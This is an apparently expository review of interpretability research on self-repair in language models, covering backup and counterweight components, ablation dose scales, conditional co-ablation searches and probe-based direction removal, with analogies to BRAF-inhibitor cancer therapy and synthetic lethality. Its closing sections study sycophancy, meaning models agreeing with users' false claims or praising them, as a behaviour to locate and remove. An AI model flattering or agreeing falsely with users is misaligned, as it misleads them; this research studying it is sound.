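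Other repair comes from erasure neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7, so together they add 0.3. If we remove the head, the neuron no longer subtracts 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3 even though the head's direct effect was 1. The formula counts the other 0.7 as self-repair.

A few such neurons can do much of the repair. In Llama 7B, the strongest of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens tested. But the strongest neurons changed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was greatest. An engineer who edits only the neurons found on a few prompts would therefore miss much of the repair on other prompts.

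The amount of repair also varied greatly between tokens for the same head. On some tokens it was close to zero, and on others it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head made the correct answer more likely. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have one clear mechanism.

### The case for backups

Much of the evidence for backups comes from the earlier task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence about Mary and John with "Mary". Attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. When the researchers who first mapped this circuit removed the name movers, other heads that had contributed little began to contribute more. The researchers called these heads backup name movers.

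Rushing and Nanda discuss a hypothesis, iterative inference, that would explain why backups exist. Under this hypothesis, many layers each improve an estimate of the answer held in the residual stream, and several heads can make the same improvement. The earliest of these heads usually makes it, so the later ones don't have to. If an engineer removes the early head, the estimate still lacks that improvement when it reaches a later head, which then makes it.

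When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups started copying the name. The backups also copy names in some ordinary text, even when nothing has been removed from the model. However, some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have backups, so the hypothesis may apply to only some functions.

### The case for counterweights

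In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that most apparent repair is the release of opposition that already existed. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

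A normal ablation tests a component at one setting. Ahmad and colleagues instead set the core neuron to a range of values and measured how later components responded. They place each value *v* on a scale:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here *m* is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two partner statements, and Δ is the partner's activation minus the original one. The scale is the reverse of most dose scales, so +1 means no edit. At 0, the neuron's activation carries no information about which of the two statements the model was given, and at −1 it equals the activation on the partner statement.

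For example, suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so *m* is 4 and Δ is −4. Setting the neuron to 4 gives λ = 0, and setting it to 2 gives λ = −1. But zero ablation gives λ = 2 × 4/(−4) = −2, which goes well past reversing the signal. With a different pair of statements, zero ablation could be a mild edit. Two studies that both "remove" a component may therefore make edits of quite different strengths.

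At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later component *r* contributed to the correct verdict. They did this by swapping in the component's activation from the partner statement and recording how much of the verdict's logit margin disappeared. Between −1 and +1, the contributions fell close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ measures how strongly the component responds to the core. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the core's signal on. For one neuron in Mistral 7B, "own" and γ are both about −0.4, so it contributes about −0.8 in the intact model and −0.4 when the core carries no signal. It still opposes the verdict in the second case, but by 0.4 less, and an ablation study would count that reduction as self-repair.

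The team tested 81 later neurons and directions that the core could affect, all chosen because their weights promote or suppress words about truth. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The fitted lines also predicted contributions at two doses left out of the fit, +½ and −½, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. Components whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82, but this alignment didn't predict the slope's sign.

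These results are evidence against backups that stay off until the core fails. However, the 68 slopes counted were only shown to be nonzero, which doesn't establish that the responses were linear. A quadratic curve predicted the held-out doses with about a sixth of the line's error. Beyond −1 the responses flattened, so the line can't predict the effect of a strong edit. The main experiments also covered only one task, with a one-word answer.

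A negative slope doesn't always mean that a component opposes the behaviour in the intact model. One attention direction in Mistral has an "own" of 0.30 and a slope of −0.08, so it contributes 0.22 before the edit and 0.30 once the core's signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues count it as a counterweight, while flagging such cases as hybrids. However, its contribution is positive from the start and then grows, as a weak backup's would. The linear law is therefore good evidence that compensation is gradual, but weaker evidence that all of it is released opposition.

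Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the components checked. This is consistent with Rushing and Nanda's larger figure, because deletion often shortens the residual stream, while replacing a neuron's value with another realistic one doesn't necessarily do so.

### Testing the backups one by one

Two further studies help to distinguish backups from counterweights. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured how much each head in GPT-2 small contributed to the right name, first with the name movers working and then with them ablated. A real backup should contribute more after the ablation. In the table, L10H2 means head 2 in layer 10, and a negative number means that the head pushes towards the wrong name.

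| Head | Original label | Name movers working | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H2 | Backup | +0.05 | +0.31 |
| L11H2 | Backup | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 | +0.27 |

L10H2 behaves as a backup should, but most of the change in L10H7 comes from no longer opposing the answer. L11H2's contribution rises by 0.60, of which 0.36 comes from the end of its opposition and 0.24 from new support.

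Surprisingly, ablating the name movers changed the contributions of three of the four backups that most resemble them by at most 0.02. One of the three, L9H0, is in the same layer as the two main name movers, so ablating those two couldn't have affected its output. The other two could have responded but barely did. All three appear to do similar work to the name movers in parallel all the time, which fits Mueller's point that several causes in a network usually add up. Removing these three heads as well would weaken the behaviour further, by about as much as removing them from the intact model would.

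Ahmad and colleagues tested their law on the same circuit, with different replacement prompts. Seven of the ten heads that the two main name movers could affect followed the law, all with negative slopes. L10H7's slope was seven times steeper than the next steepest. Both studies therefore find that the largest response comes from a head that normally opposes the answer. But Ahmad and colleagues also count L10H2 among their seven counterweights, while according to Vaidyanathan and colleagues it slightly supports the answer in the intact model, so part of the dispute is about what to call such a component.

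### How much comes from each

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured both kinds of compensation on the same task in larger models. They removed retrieval heads, which find the right name in the prompt and raise its logit, and divided the result into parts that add up exactly:

loss at the output = direct effect removed − released suppression − response of other components − normalisation

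Some heads, such as L10H7, lower the logit of a name that the model is already about to produce. If removing other heads makes the model less likely to produce that name, these heads lower its logit less, which is called released suppression. When ten retrieval heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model made up 0.97 logits. Released suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, other components for 0.51, and normalisation for about 0.14.

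Release can contribute no more than the suppression that was originally present, which was 0.41 logits in GPT-2 XL. After the researchers removed twenty heads, the other components contributed at least twice as much as release did. Removing ten heads from Pythia-410M one at a time produced a similar pattern. Suppression fell almost to zero by the tenth head, while the other components' response grew.

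The mixture differed greatly between models. In the next comparison, the researchers removed a direct effect of about 0.8 logits from each.

| Pythia model | Direct effect removed | Released suppression | Other components | Normalisation | Loss at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

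A negative loss means the model favoured the right name more strongly after the damage. Pythia-410M recovered mainly through reduced suppression, whereas Pythia-1B recovered entirely through other components, with a single head supplying most of the positive attention response.

The "other components" column probably includes some released opposition too. Gupta and colleagues counted only two suppression heads per model, so an erasure neuron that subtracts less after the edit would fall into this column. Their figure for release is therefore better read as a minimum, and their figure for backups as a rough maximum.

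In one test, they also removed the retrieval heads' signal only from the inputs of selected later heads. The suppression heads suppressed less, as they had after a full ablation, but the backup heads barely responded. Suppression heads therefore seem to read the lost signal directly, while backup heads depend on wider changes in the model. This difference is hard to explain if all compensation has one mechanism.

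Larger models repaired less of the damage. About two thirds of the removed effect reached the output in Pythia-12B, whereas none did in the 410M model. Rounding the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits instead of ablating them gave a similar trend, with 55% of the lost effect reaching the output at 410M and 91% at 12B. But size can't be the only factor, because the 7B Chinchilla model repaired about 70% of the damage in its middle layers. That study removed whole layers and tested factual recall, so the amount of repair may depend on the task and on the part removed. None of these studies measured repair for traits such as sycophancy.

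### What a second edit would do

Suppose a behaviour has a score of 2, and component A directly adds 1 to it. Removing A lowers the score by only 0.3, because a second component makes up the other 0.7. That component could be a backup, whose contribution rises from 0 to 0.7 when A is removed, or a counterweight, whose contribution rises from −0.7 to 0.

| Edit | Score with a backup | Score with a counterweight |
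|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Remove A | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Remove the second component only | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Remove both | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Remove A and hold the second at its original output | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Removing a backup along with A completes the edit, while removing a pure counterweight along with A has no further effect. Removing the counterweight alone makes the behaviour stronger. An engineer can tell a backup from a counterweight by comparing the effect of removing the second component from the intact model with the effect of removing it after A has been removed. A search method called conditional co-ablation automates this comparison.

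An engineer needs to measure the effect of removing a component like L11H2 both in the intact model and after removing the name movers. In the intact model, removing L11H2 strengthens the behaviour, so the engineer might rule it out as a target. Once the name movers are gone, L11H2 supports the behaviour and becomes worth removing.

Holding a component at its original output works in either case, because the component can then neither add support nor stop opposing the behaviour. When Gupta and colleagues held the selected backup heads fixed in Pythia-12B, the loss at the output rose from 0.58 to 0.88 logits, and holding the suppression heads fixed as well raised it to 1.02. In Pythia-410M, fixing the backups only moved the loss from −0.07 to 0.08, while fixing both groups raised it to 0.73. The drawback is that the engineer has to run the unedited model on the same text to get the original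 outputs.

Removing more components can reverse some of an edit's effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the name circuit in GPT-2 small, which lowered the right name's advantage over the wrong one by 4.75 logits. Ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raised the right name's advantage while the circuit was intact but lowered it once the circuit was ablated, so removing them as well restored about 1.1 logits.

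Counterweights can also respond more as an edit becomes more complete. In the models with two core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues found that weakening both slightly produced a larger response than the sum of the responses to weakening each alone. An engineer who adds up the results of separate edits would then overestimate the effect of combining them.

### BRAF inhibitors in colorectal cancer

In cancer treatment, blocking one component can lift a restraint on others while a second route remains available. *Effective MAPK Inhibition is critical for therapeutic responses in colorectal cancer* (Ahronian and Corcoran, 2015) reports that about 10% of colorectal cancers have a mutation that activates BRAF, part of a chain of proteins that promotes cell growth. A receptor on the cell surface, EGFR, activates RAS, which activates BRAF and a related protein, CRAF. These in turn activate MEK, which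 activates ERK. ERK promotes growth, but it also restrains the start of the chain through negative feedback.

Drugs that block mutant BRAF have a response rate of 60% to 80% in melanoma (Corcoran, 2012, in *Collaboration in Cancer Drug Trials, 2012 Chabner Colloquium*), but only about 5% in colorectal cancer. *Recent and Future Strategies to Overcome Resistance to Targeted Therapies and Immunotherapies* explains the likely cause. Blocking BRAF lowers ERK activity, which removes the negative feedback on RAS. RAS then becomes more active, driven mainly by EGFR, and restarts the signalling in a form that the drug doesn't block. Colorectal cancers have more active EGFR than melanomas, so they are better able to recover.

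Laboratory results support this explanation. According to *Targeting BRAF and RAS in Colorectal Cancer*, the active form of ERK rose again in colorectal cancer cells within 24 hours of treatment with the BRAF inhibitor vemurafenib. *ErbB-3 activation by NRG-1β sustains growth and promotes vemurafenib resistance* reports a more direct test of EGFR's role. Vemurafenib strongly inhibited two lines of BRAF-mutant cells grown without growth factors, but adding EGF, which activates EGFR, completely restored their growth.

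The obvious second treatment is to block EGFR. In the BEACON trial, previously treated patients received the BRAF inhibitor encorafenib and the EGFR antibody cetuximab, with or without a MEK inhibitor. The control group received cetuximab and chemotherapy. *EGFR Signaling in Colorectal Cancer* reports median survival of 8.4 months with the two drugs, 9.0 with all three and 5.4 in the control group. Tumours responded in 26% of patients on the three drugs and 2% of controls.

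In separate trials, about 5% of patients responded to blocking BRAF alone, 2% to blocking EGFR alongside chemotherapy, and 26% to blocking both along with MEK. This resembles the earlier parallel network, where removing both components had a much larger effect than removing either one. The comparison is rough because the patients and the other drugs differed between trials.

The BREAKWATER trial compared two first treatments: encorafenib and cetuximab with chemotherapy, and standard chemotherapy with or without another antibody. *Encorafenib, cetuximab and chemotherapy in BRAF-mutant colorectal cancer* reports response rates of 60.9% with the encorafenib combination and 40.0% with standard treatment, and serious adverse events in 37.7% and 34.6% of patients. *Eastern Canadian Gastrointestinal Cancer Consensus Conference 2025* reports later results, with a median survival of 30.3 months against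 15.1, and a median of 12.8 months against 7.1 before the cancer progressed or the patient died.

The combination clearly helps patients, but BREAKWATER doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from blocking EGFR, because no group received a BRAF inhibitor without cetuximab. *Report from the 27th Annual Western Canadian Gastrointestinal Cancer Consensus Conference* notes that one group received the two drugs without chemotherapy, but the investigators stopped it after 158 patients. The evidence that blocking EGFR fixes the specific problem comes more from the cell experiments and the earlier failure of BRAF inhibitors alone.

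ERK feedback acts as a counterweight because it restrains growth signals before treatment and weakens when BRAF activity falls. Growth signals then flow from EGFR through CRAF, which is a second route, as in the backup explanation. The useful second drug blocks this route, whereas a drug that blocked the feedback would release the same growth signals. L11H2 has the same mixture of roles, which suggests that an engineer who finds a counterweight should also check whether weakening it lets another component support the behaviour.

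ERK acts over hours on proteins earlier in its chain, whereas signals in a language model only move forward through the layers while it processes a token. In the model, a component that counteracts another therefore has to come after it. Any recovery over the course of a long answer would need a separate explanation.

### Knockouts and knockdowns

Genetics offers a case closer to the backup explanation. Biologists can disable a gene permanently by mutating its DNA (a knockout) or reduce its output by interfering with its messenger RNA (a knockdown). In zebrafish, knocking down the gene *egfl7* disrupts blood vessels, but many fish with a mutated copy develop almost normally, even though a knockout is more complete. The mutants produce more of certain related proteins, which can partly compensate for the loss.

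In several genes with this pattern, the breakdown of faulty messenger RNA from the mutated gene seems to trigger the compensation, rather than the missing protein. Mutations that prevent the cell from making the RNA can therefore cause more harm than mutations that leave a faulty version. Some knockdown chemicals are also toxic themselves, so not every difference between knockdown and mutation comes from compensation.

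The increase in related proteins resembles a backup, but whether it happens depends partly on the method of removal. Ablation has a similar problem, because normalisation can compensate more when a component's output is deleted than when it is replaced with a realistic value. If the compensation disappears when an engineer changes the replacement value, the model may have no backup.

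## Finding every route that carries a behaviour

An engineer can't remove a backup, or hold it at its original output, without knowing which component it is. Testing components one at a time works poorly, because a backup may do almost nothing until another component fails. The missing route may also be another copy of the signal within a single layer, rather than a separate component. If some of the behaviour remains after an edit, the edit may still have worked, and what remains may be a different behaviour with the same name.

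### Why tests on the intact model miss backups

Most search methods score each component while the rest of the model is working normally. They either ablate one component at a time or use gradients, which estimate how much the output would change if a component's output changed slightly. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, proved that scores built from these measurements can't distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component. A simplified version of their example has a main route *q*, a backup *b* and an irrelevant component *n*:

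logit of the right answer = q + (1 − q) × b

Here *q* is 1 while the main route works and 0 once an engineer removes it, and both *b* and *n* have an activation of 1. In the intact model, the formula multiplies *b* by zero, so removing *b* or changing it slightly has no effect. Doing the same to *n* has no effect either, because *n* doesn't appear in the formula. Any score computed from these measurements must therefore rank *b* and *n* equally. When *q* is 0, removing *b* lowers the logit from 1 to 0, while removing *n* still changes nothing.

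Backups in real models are seldom completely dormant. L10H6, a documented backup head in GPT-2 small, directly adds 0.07 to the right name's advantage in the intact model and 0.21 after the name movers are removed. An ordinary search of the intact model could detect the 0.07, but it would rank L10H6 below many heads that matter more there.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues' method looks for components whose importance grows when the known ones fail. It has five steps:

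1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and record its logits.
2. Remove each candidate on its own and measure how much the logits change.
3. Restore the candidates, remove all the known components together, and record the new logits.
4. With the known components still missing, remove each candidate as well and measure the change from step 3.
5. Subtract each candidate's result in step 2 from its result in step 4, and rank the candidates by the difference.

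The size of a change to the logits is its variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by the probability the intact model gave it. A change that adds the same amount to every logit has zero variance and doesn't affect the model's output probabilities.

A head that was important all along has a large effect in both steps, so subtracting one effect from the other leaves a small score. A head that only counteracts the known components has less to counteract once they are removed, so its score is negative.

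The search needs two runs per candidate and no gradients. For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, it takes 283 runs, plus one of the intact model. With 48 prompts on one GPU, scoring took about six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B. Testing each candidate against each known component separately would take 567 runs in GPT-2 small and would miss any interaction among three or more heads.

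### The results in GPT-2 small

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the task where GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name. They used the three main name movers as the known components, and earlier researchers had documented eight backups. In the intact model, the right name's logit exceeds the wrong name's by 2.57. The table gives the reduction in this margin.

| Heads removed | Sum of the single removals | Removed together |
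|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone reduces the model's margin by about a tenth, but removing both reduces it by half. This is close to the parallel network described earlier. However, half the margin remains, so these eleven heads can't be the model's only source of the right name.

The direct effects also suggest that the backups account for only part of the compensation. After the name movers were removed, the eight backups' combined contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The combined contribution of the remaining 133 heads rose slightly more, from −0.77 to 0.39, and about two thirds of that rise came from their negative total shrinking to zero.

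The researchers used AUC to measure how well the ranking recovered the documented backups. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head after the name movers | 0.758 |
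| Growth between the two conditions | 0.941 |

An AUC of 0.941 still gives a rough shortlist, because only eight of the 141 candidates are backups. Four of them ranked in the top eight, and about six in the top 20. Dividing the step 4 result by the step 2 result, instead of subtracting, gave an AUC of 0.984 and put all eight backups in the top 20. The difference between the two rankings wasn't statistically significant, and the ratio can become unstable when a head's effect in the intact model is close to zero. But the ratio needs no extra runs, so it makes sense to calculate both.

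The eight labels favour this kind of search because the original researchers identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second reference set without removing anything, using five weakly contributing heads that resembled name movers. The growth score recovered these with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single removals.

The search depends on the known components being right. Starting from one name mover still gave an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the full set of name movers lowered it to 0.74. Sets of three wrong heads that did similar damage to the output gave about 0.40, which is worse than guessing. A short list of components an engineer is sure about is therefore a better starting point than a long list of possible ones.

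### Checking the shortlist

A head with a high growth score may not support the behaviour, because the score measures any change in the output. Gong and colleagues tested their top eight heads by removing the name movers and holding those eight at their original outputs. Holding them fixed lowered the margin by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads, although the result for random heads varied widely.

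This check has its own weakness. Eight heads chosen by the best gradient-based score included no documented backups, yet holding them fixed produced a drop of 1.36, possibly because some of them were counterweights. An engineer can distinguish counterweights from backups with the before-and-after comparison described earlier.

The same comparison could reveal heads that the growth score misses, such as L11H2, which switches from opposing the right name to supporting it. The growth score doesn't account for the direction of an effect, so a head like this may seem about equally important in both conditions and rank low.

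The backups also responded to partial damage. When the researchers halved the name movers' outputs, the average harm from removing a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.076, about halfway to the 0.104 it reached when they removed the name movers entirely. It may therefore be possible to search for backups while applying the intended edit at a usable strength, instead of removing whole components. The experiment only scaled down attention heads, so nobody has shown that this works with a steering vector.

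After confirming a backup, an engineer can add it to the known components and search again. Later rounds don't repeat the single removals in step 2, so each takes about half as much compute as the first. The engineer can reasonably stop when removing the new candidates does no more damage than removing random components of the same kind.

### How well the search works in other models

No other model has a documented set of backups to test against, so Gong and colleagues used a different test on eight models from other families, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. In the task, the model continues a repeated sequence of random tokens. Models do this partly with induction heads, which find the previous occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. They removed the four strongest induction heads, and then ten more heads chosen by each search method.

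In all eight models, ablating the ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than ablating ten random heads, by a factor of 1.9 to 22. But simpler methods often did as much damage. Choosing the heads with the largest effect in the intact model did more damage than conditional co-ablation in three of the eight models, including Llama 3.1 8B, where the factors were 3.8 and 2.9 respectively. The best gradient-based score averaged 6.9 across model families, slightly ahead of 6.7 for conditional co-ablation.

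These results don't contradict the proof, because the task gives credit for finding any head that still matters, whether or not it was dormant. They suggest that ordinary scores can find many of the components worth removing next, and that conditional co-ablation is most useful for finding those that ordinary scores miss. The method's link with measured repair was also weak outside the documented case. Over 12 tests with four kinds of attention head, the average rank correlation was 0.12, though it was positive in 11.

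None of these tasks resembles sycophancy or honesty. For such traits, an engineer usually has a steering vector but no confirmed list of components to start from, and the method doesn't produce one.

### Synthetic lethality

Geneticists do a closely related search for pairs of genes that are synthetically lethal, meaning that a cell survives the loss of either gene but dies, or grows much less well, when it loses both. *A compendium of synthetic lethal gene pairs* gives PARP inhibitors as the best clinical example. Cells use the BRCA1 and BRCA2 proteins to repair damaged DNA. *CRISPRing through time* explains that cancer cells with BRCA mutations can still repair DNA through another protein, PARP1. A PARP inhibitor kills these cells by blocking that second route, while healthy cells can still use BRCA.

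Screens that disable one gene at a time miss many such pairs. In *Multiplex enCas12a screens detect functional buffering among paralogs*, Dede, McLaughlin and colleagues (2020) found that half of all constantly expressed genes never appeared as essential in any of the single-gene screens they examined. Many of these genes were paralogs, which are copies of one ancestral gene and can often replace each other. According to *Efficient gene knockout and genetic interaction screening*, single-gene screens even missed that MEK and ERK, the growth proteins from the BRAF example, are critical to cancer cells.

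Geneticists find the pairs by disabling two genes in the same cell. *CRISPRing through time* describes screens in which each guide molecule targets either a gene or a sequence that the genome doesn't contain. One experiment therefore measures the effect of losing each gene alone and of losing both, much like steps 2 and 4 of conditional co-ablation.

Testing every pair is rarely practical. The roughly 20,000 human genes form about 200 million pairs, and even the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B form more than 500,000. Dede and colleagues narrowed their search to about 400 pairs of paralogs. An engineer can similarly start with components that resemble the known ones. In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the right name identified the backup heads with an AUC of 0.96, without any ablation. Ranking them by how closely their activity tracked that of the name movers gave an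 AUC of 0.93.

This shortcut only finds backups that look like the component they replace. BRCA1 and PARP1 aren't paralogs and repair DNA in different ways, so a search limited to similar genes would have missed the pair. An engineer also can't use attention to the right name as a clue without already knowing what the name movers do.

Whether a gene has a working backup can depend on the cell. *Paralog buffering contributes to the variable essentiality of genes* examined paralogs that are essential in some cancer cell lines but not in others. For 13% to 17% of them, the gene was essential in the cell lines where a paralog was less active. Self-repair in language models similarly varies between prompts.

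Reproducibility is another concern. *Z-scores outperform similar methods for analyzing CRISPR paralog synthetic lethality screens* reports that the results of paralog screens overlap by only about 50%. Conditional co-ablation was more stable, as most of the top eight heads stayed the same when Gong and colleagues drew new prompts from the same template. That is an easier test than repeating the search with a different task or a different measure of the behaviour.

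The cancer treatment is harder to apply to models than the screen. A tumour with a BRCA mutation has already lost one DNA repair route, so a single drug that blocks another is enough, and the patient's healthy cells survive because they can still use the first. In a model, an engineer usually has to block both routes, which also changes how the model handles ordinary text.

### Searching within a layer

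Removing whole components can't show how many copies of a signal a layer holds. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, illustrates the problem with a layer of two numbers, both equal to the property *y* that a probe is looking for:

h = (y, y)

Suppose a layer stores y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe learns to read the first number. Directional ablation then gives h′ = (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read *y* perfectly from the second number. The behaviour disappears if later layers use the first number and is unchanged if they use the second. Because *y* is still in the layer in both cases, neither result shows whether the model needs it.

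Jiang ablated one direction in small models trained on tasks such as parity (whether a string so far contains an odd number of 1s), then refitted a probe. In 58 of 60 models, the refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. Fitting a second probe takes little compute, and it would help to interpret cases like Jalal-Kamali's, where Llama still asked clarifying questions after one direction was removed at all 80 layers. If the second probe succeeded, it would show that the layers still contained the signal in another direction.

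Jiang used an existing method, iterative nullspace projection, to find the other copies. The engineer fits a probe, removes its direction from the activations, fits a new probe to what remains, and repeats until no linear probe does better than guessing. As a final test, the engineer deletes all the collected directions while the model runs and measures how much of the behaviour is left.

As a control, Jiang also deleted an equal number of random directions. The table gives the share of above-chance accuracy that four-layer transformers lost. Each layer had 128 dimensions.

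| Task | Directions deleted | Loss with the probes' directions | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 32 | 52% | 0% |
| Parity | about 96 | 95% | 0.1% |
| Bracket depth | 32 | 83% | 4% |
| Bracket depth | 100 | 93% | 59% |

On the parity task, the model depended on the signal for almost all its accuracy, but Jiang reports that deleting a single direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. From that result alone, an engineer might have concluded that the model hardly used the signal. The comparison with random deletions matters on the bracket task, where the model must count the open brackets. Deleting 100 random directions would also have caused much of the loss, so the result at 32 directions is more informative.

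Wider layers are harder to clear. Jiang repeated the test on two pretrained models with 768 dimensions per layer, after fine-tuning them on the same tasks. In only four of the 16 runs did the probe fall to chance after Jiang removed up to 256 directions. On parity, Pythia-160M still lost 71% of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 2% when Jiang removed random directions, but the result varied greatly between runs. When the process stops before the probe reaches chance, the measured loss is probably an underestimate, and the engineer should report what a new probe can still decode.

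Probe accuracy is also a poor guide to which layer to search. On the bracket task, the most accurate probe for Pythia-160M was in layer 11, but removing the probe's direction lowered task accuracy most in layer 7, by about 30 points.

Redundant components can write to the same subspace, so an edit that covers enough directions there can affect them all. In the first layer of the bracket transformer, all four attention heads had nearly identical attention patterns, so the model could probably do without any one of them. But they all wrote to the same part of the residual stream, and deleting 32 directions there removed most of the model's ability at the task.

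### Copies that a linear probe can't read

Iterative nullspace projection stops when linear probes fail, but later layers can also use nonlinear information. Suppose a layer stores *y* in the signs of two numbers, so that *y* is 1 when the signs match and 0 when they differ:

| First number | Second number | Product | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
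| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

If the four cases are equally common, both numbers average zero whether *y* is 1 or 0. A logistic regression probe, the kind that Jiang used, learns weights of zero and does no better than chance. The method would find no direction to delete, although an MLP layer could easily compute whether the signs match.

One of Jiang's runs may be an example. After Jiang removed 23 directions from a small model trained on parity, a new probe scored 0.514, where guessing gives 0.5, but the model still solved the task as well as before. The experiment doesn't show how, though a nonlinear copy is one explanation.

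Jiang also trained nonlinear probes on the intact models, and they improved on the linear ones by at most 0.75 percentage points at the layers that mattered most. This is weak evidence against nonlinear copies, because the linear probes were already at least 99% accurate and a second copy of the same information could barely raise the score. Training the nonlinear probe after deleting the linear directions would be more informative. Even that can't rule out every copy, because in earlier work that Jiang cites, blocking one type of nonlinear probe didn't protect against another.

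### Whether the behaviour is one thing

A search can only find the routes that carry what the behaviour score measures. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) separated two behaviours that people often call sycophancy: agreeing with a user's false claim and praising the user. They also tracked genuine agreement, where the user's claim is true. To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, they used only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

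In early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Steering towards sycophantic agreement changed its rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the largest change in the other two behaviours averaged 1.0 point. Steering was less selective in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering praise changed it by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

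A steering vector made from mixed examples can change both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise, because it partly overlaps with the direction for each. If it overlaps more with agreement than with praise, the edited model will keep flattering users after it has stopped agreeing with their mistakes. An engineer who sees only a combined score might then look for a backup circuit that doesn't exist. But the main experiment mostly added sycophancy to a model that showed almost none, so it's weaker evidence about removing each kind separately.

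In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) divided agreement further by its apparent motive. They gave Gemma 2 9B 948 descriptions of social pressure, each with instructions to adopt either a neutral persona or that of someone who agrees in order to keep harmony, win approval or avoid conflict. Another language model, choosing among these four personas and a fifth that resisted flattery, identified the persona from the reply only 57.8% of the time. A linear probe on the activations perfectly separated the three sycophantic personas and the neutral one.

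The researchers then tested whether a few directions were sufficient to produce each mode, and whether they were necessary for it. To test sufficiency, they injected eight directions at layer 18 while the model played the neutral persona, and measured how much of the shift towards sycophancy this recovered. To test necessity, they removed 32 directions at layer 22 while the model played the sycophantic persona.

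| Mode | Shift recovered by injection (mean ± standard deviation) | Effect of removal, relative to zeroing the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping harmony | 0.86 ± 2.30 | 6.3% |
| Winning approval | 0.98 ± 0.34 | 0.8% |
| Avoiding conflict | 0.40 ± 2.32 | 1.2% |

Choosing the directions another way raised the effect of removing them to 6.8% for approval-seeking. Jain and colleagues concluded that a few directions can produce a mode, but that the model represents it redundantly and can sustain it without them. Of the injection results, only the one for approval-seeking is reliable. For conflict avoidance, average recovery fell from 1.53 with four directions to 0.40 with eight and 0.12 with 16.

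The removal result is hard to interpret because the persona instructions stayed in the prompt. The edit acted on only the last token at one layer, so attention heads in later layers could still read the instructions from earlier tokens. The mode may have survived because these heads restored it from the prompt, which wouldn't happen with sycophancy that comes from training.

The scale of the measurement is a bigger problem. Removal counted as 100% effective only if it changed the next-token probabilities as much as zeroing the whole layer, which destroys far more than sycophancy. Other figures in the paper, which use KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ), give a rough idea of what a perfect edit would have scored.

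For the harmony persona, ablating ten heads together produced a divergence of 0.070, which the paper equates to 4.4% of the effect of zeroing a full layer. Zeroing the layer would therefore produce a divergence of about 1.6. Near the model's final layer, this persona differed from the neutral one by only 0.11 in total, so an edit that cancelled the persona completely might score about 7% (0.11/1.6). The actual edit scored 6.3%. The same calculation gives about 3% for approval-seeking and 1% for conflict avoidance.

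These estimates combine figures from different experiments, and an edit can change the probabilities without making them more neutral. So they don't show that the removal worked, only that a score below 7% isn't good evidence that it failed. The test also looked only at the first token of the reply, which often can't reveal sycophancy. In the paper's example, the approval-seeking, conflict-avoiding and neutral replies all begin with "That". Counting sycophantic answers before and after the edit would be a better test of redundancy.

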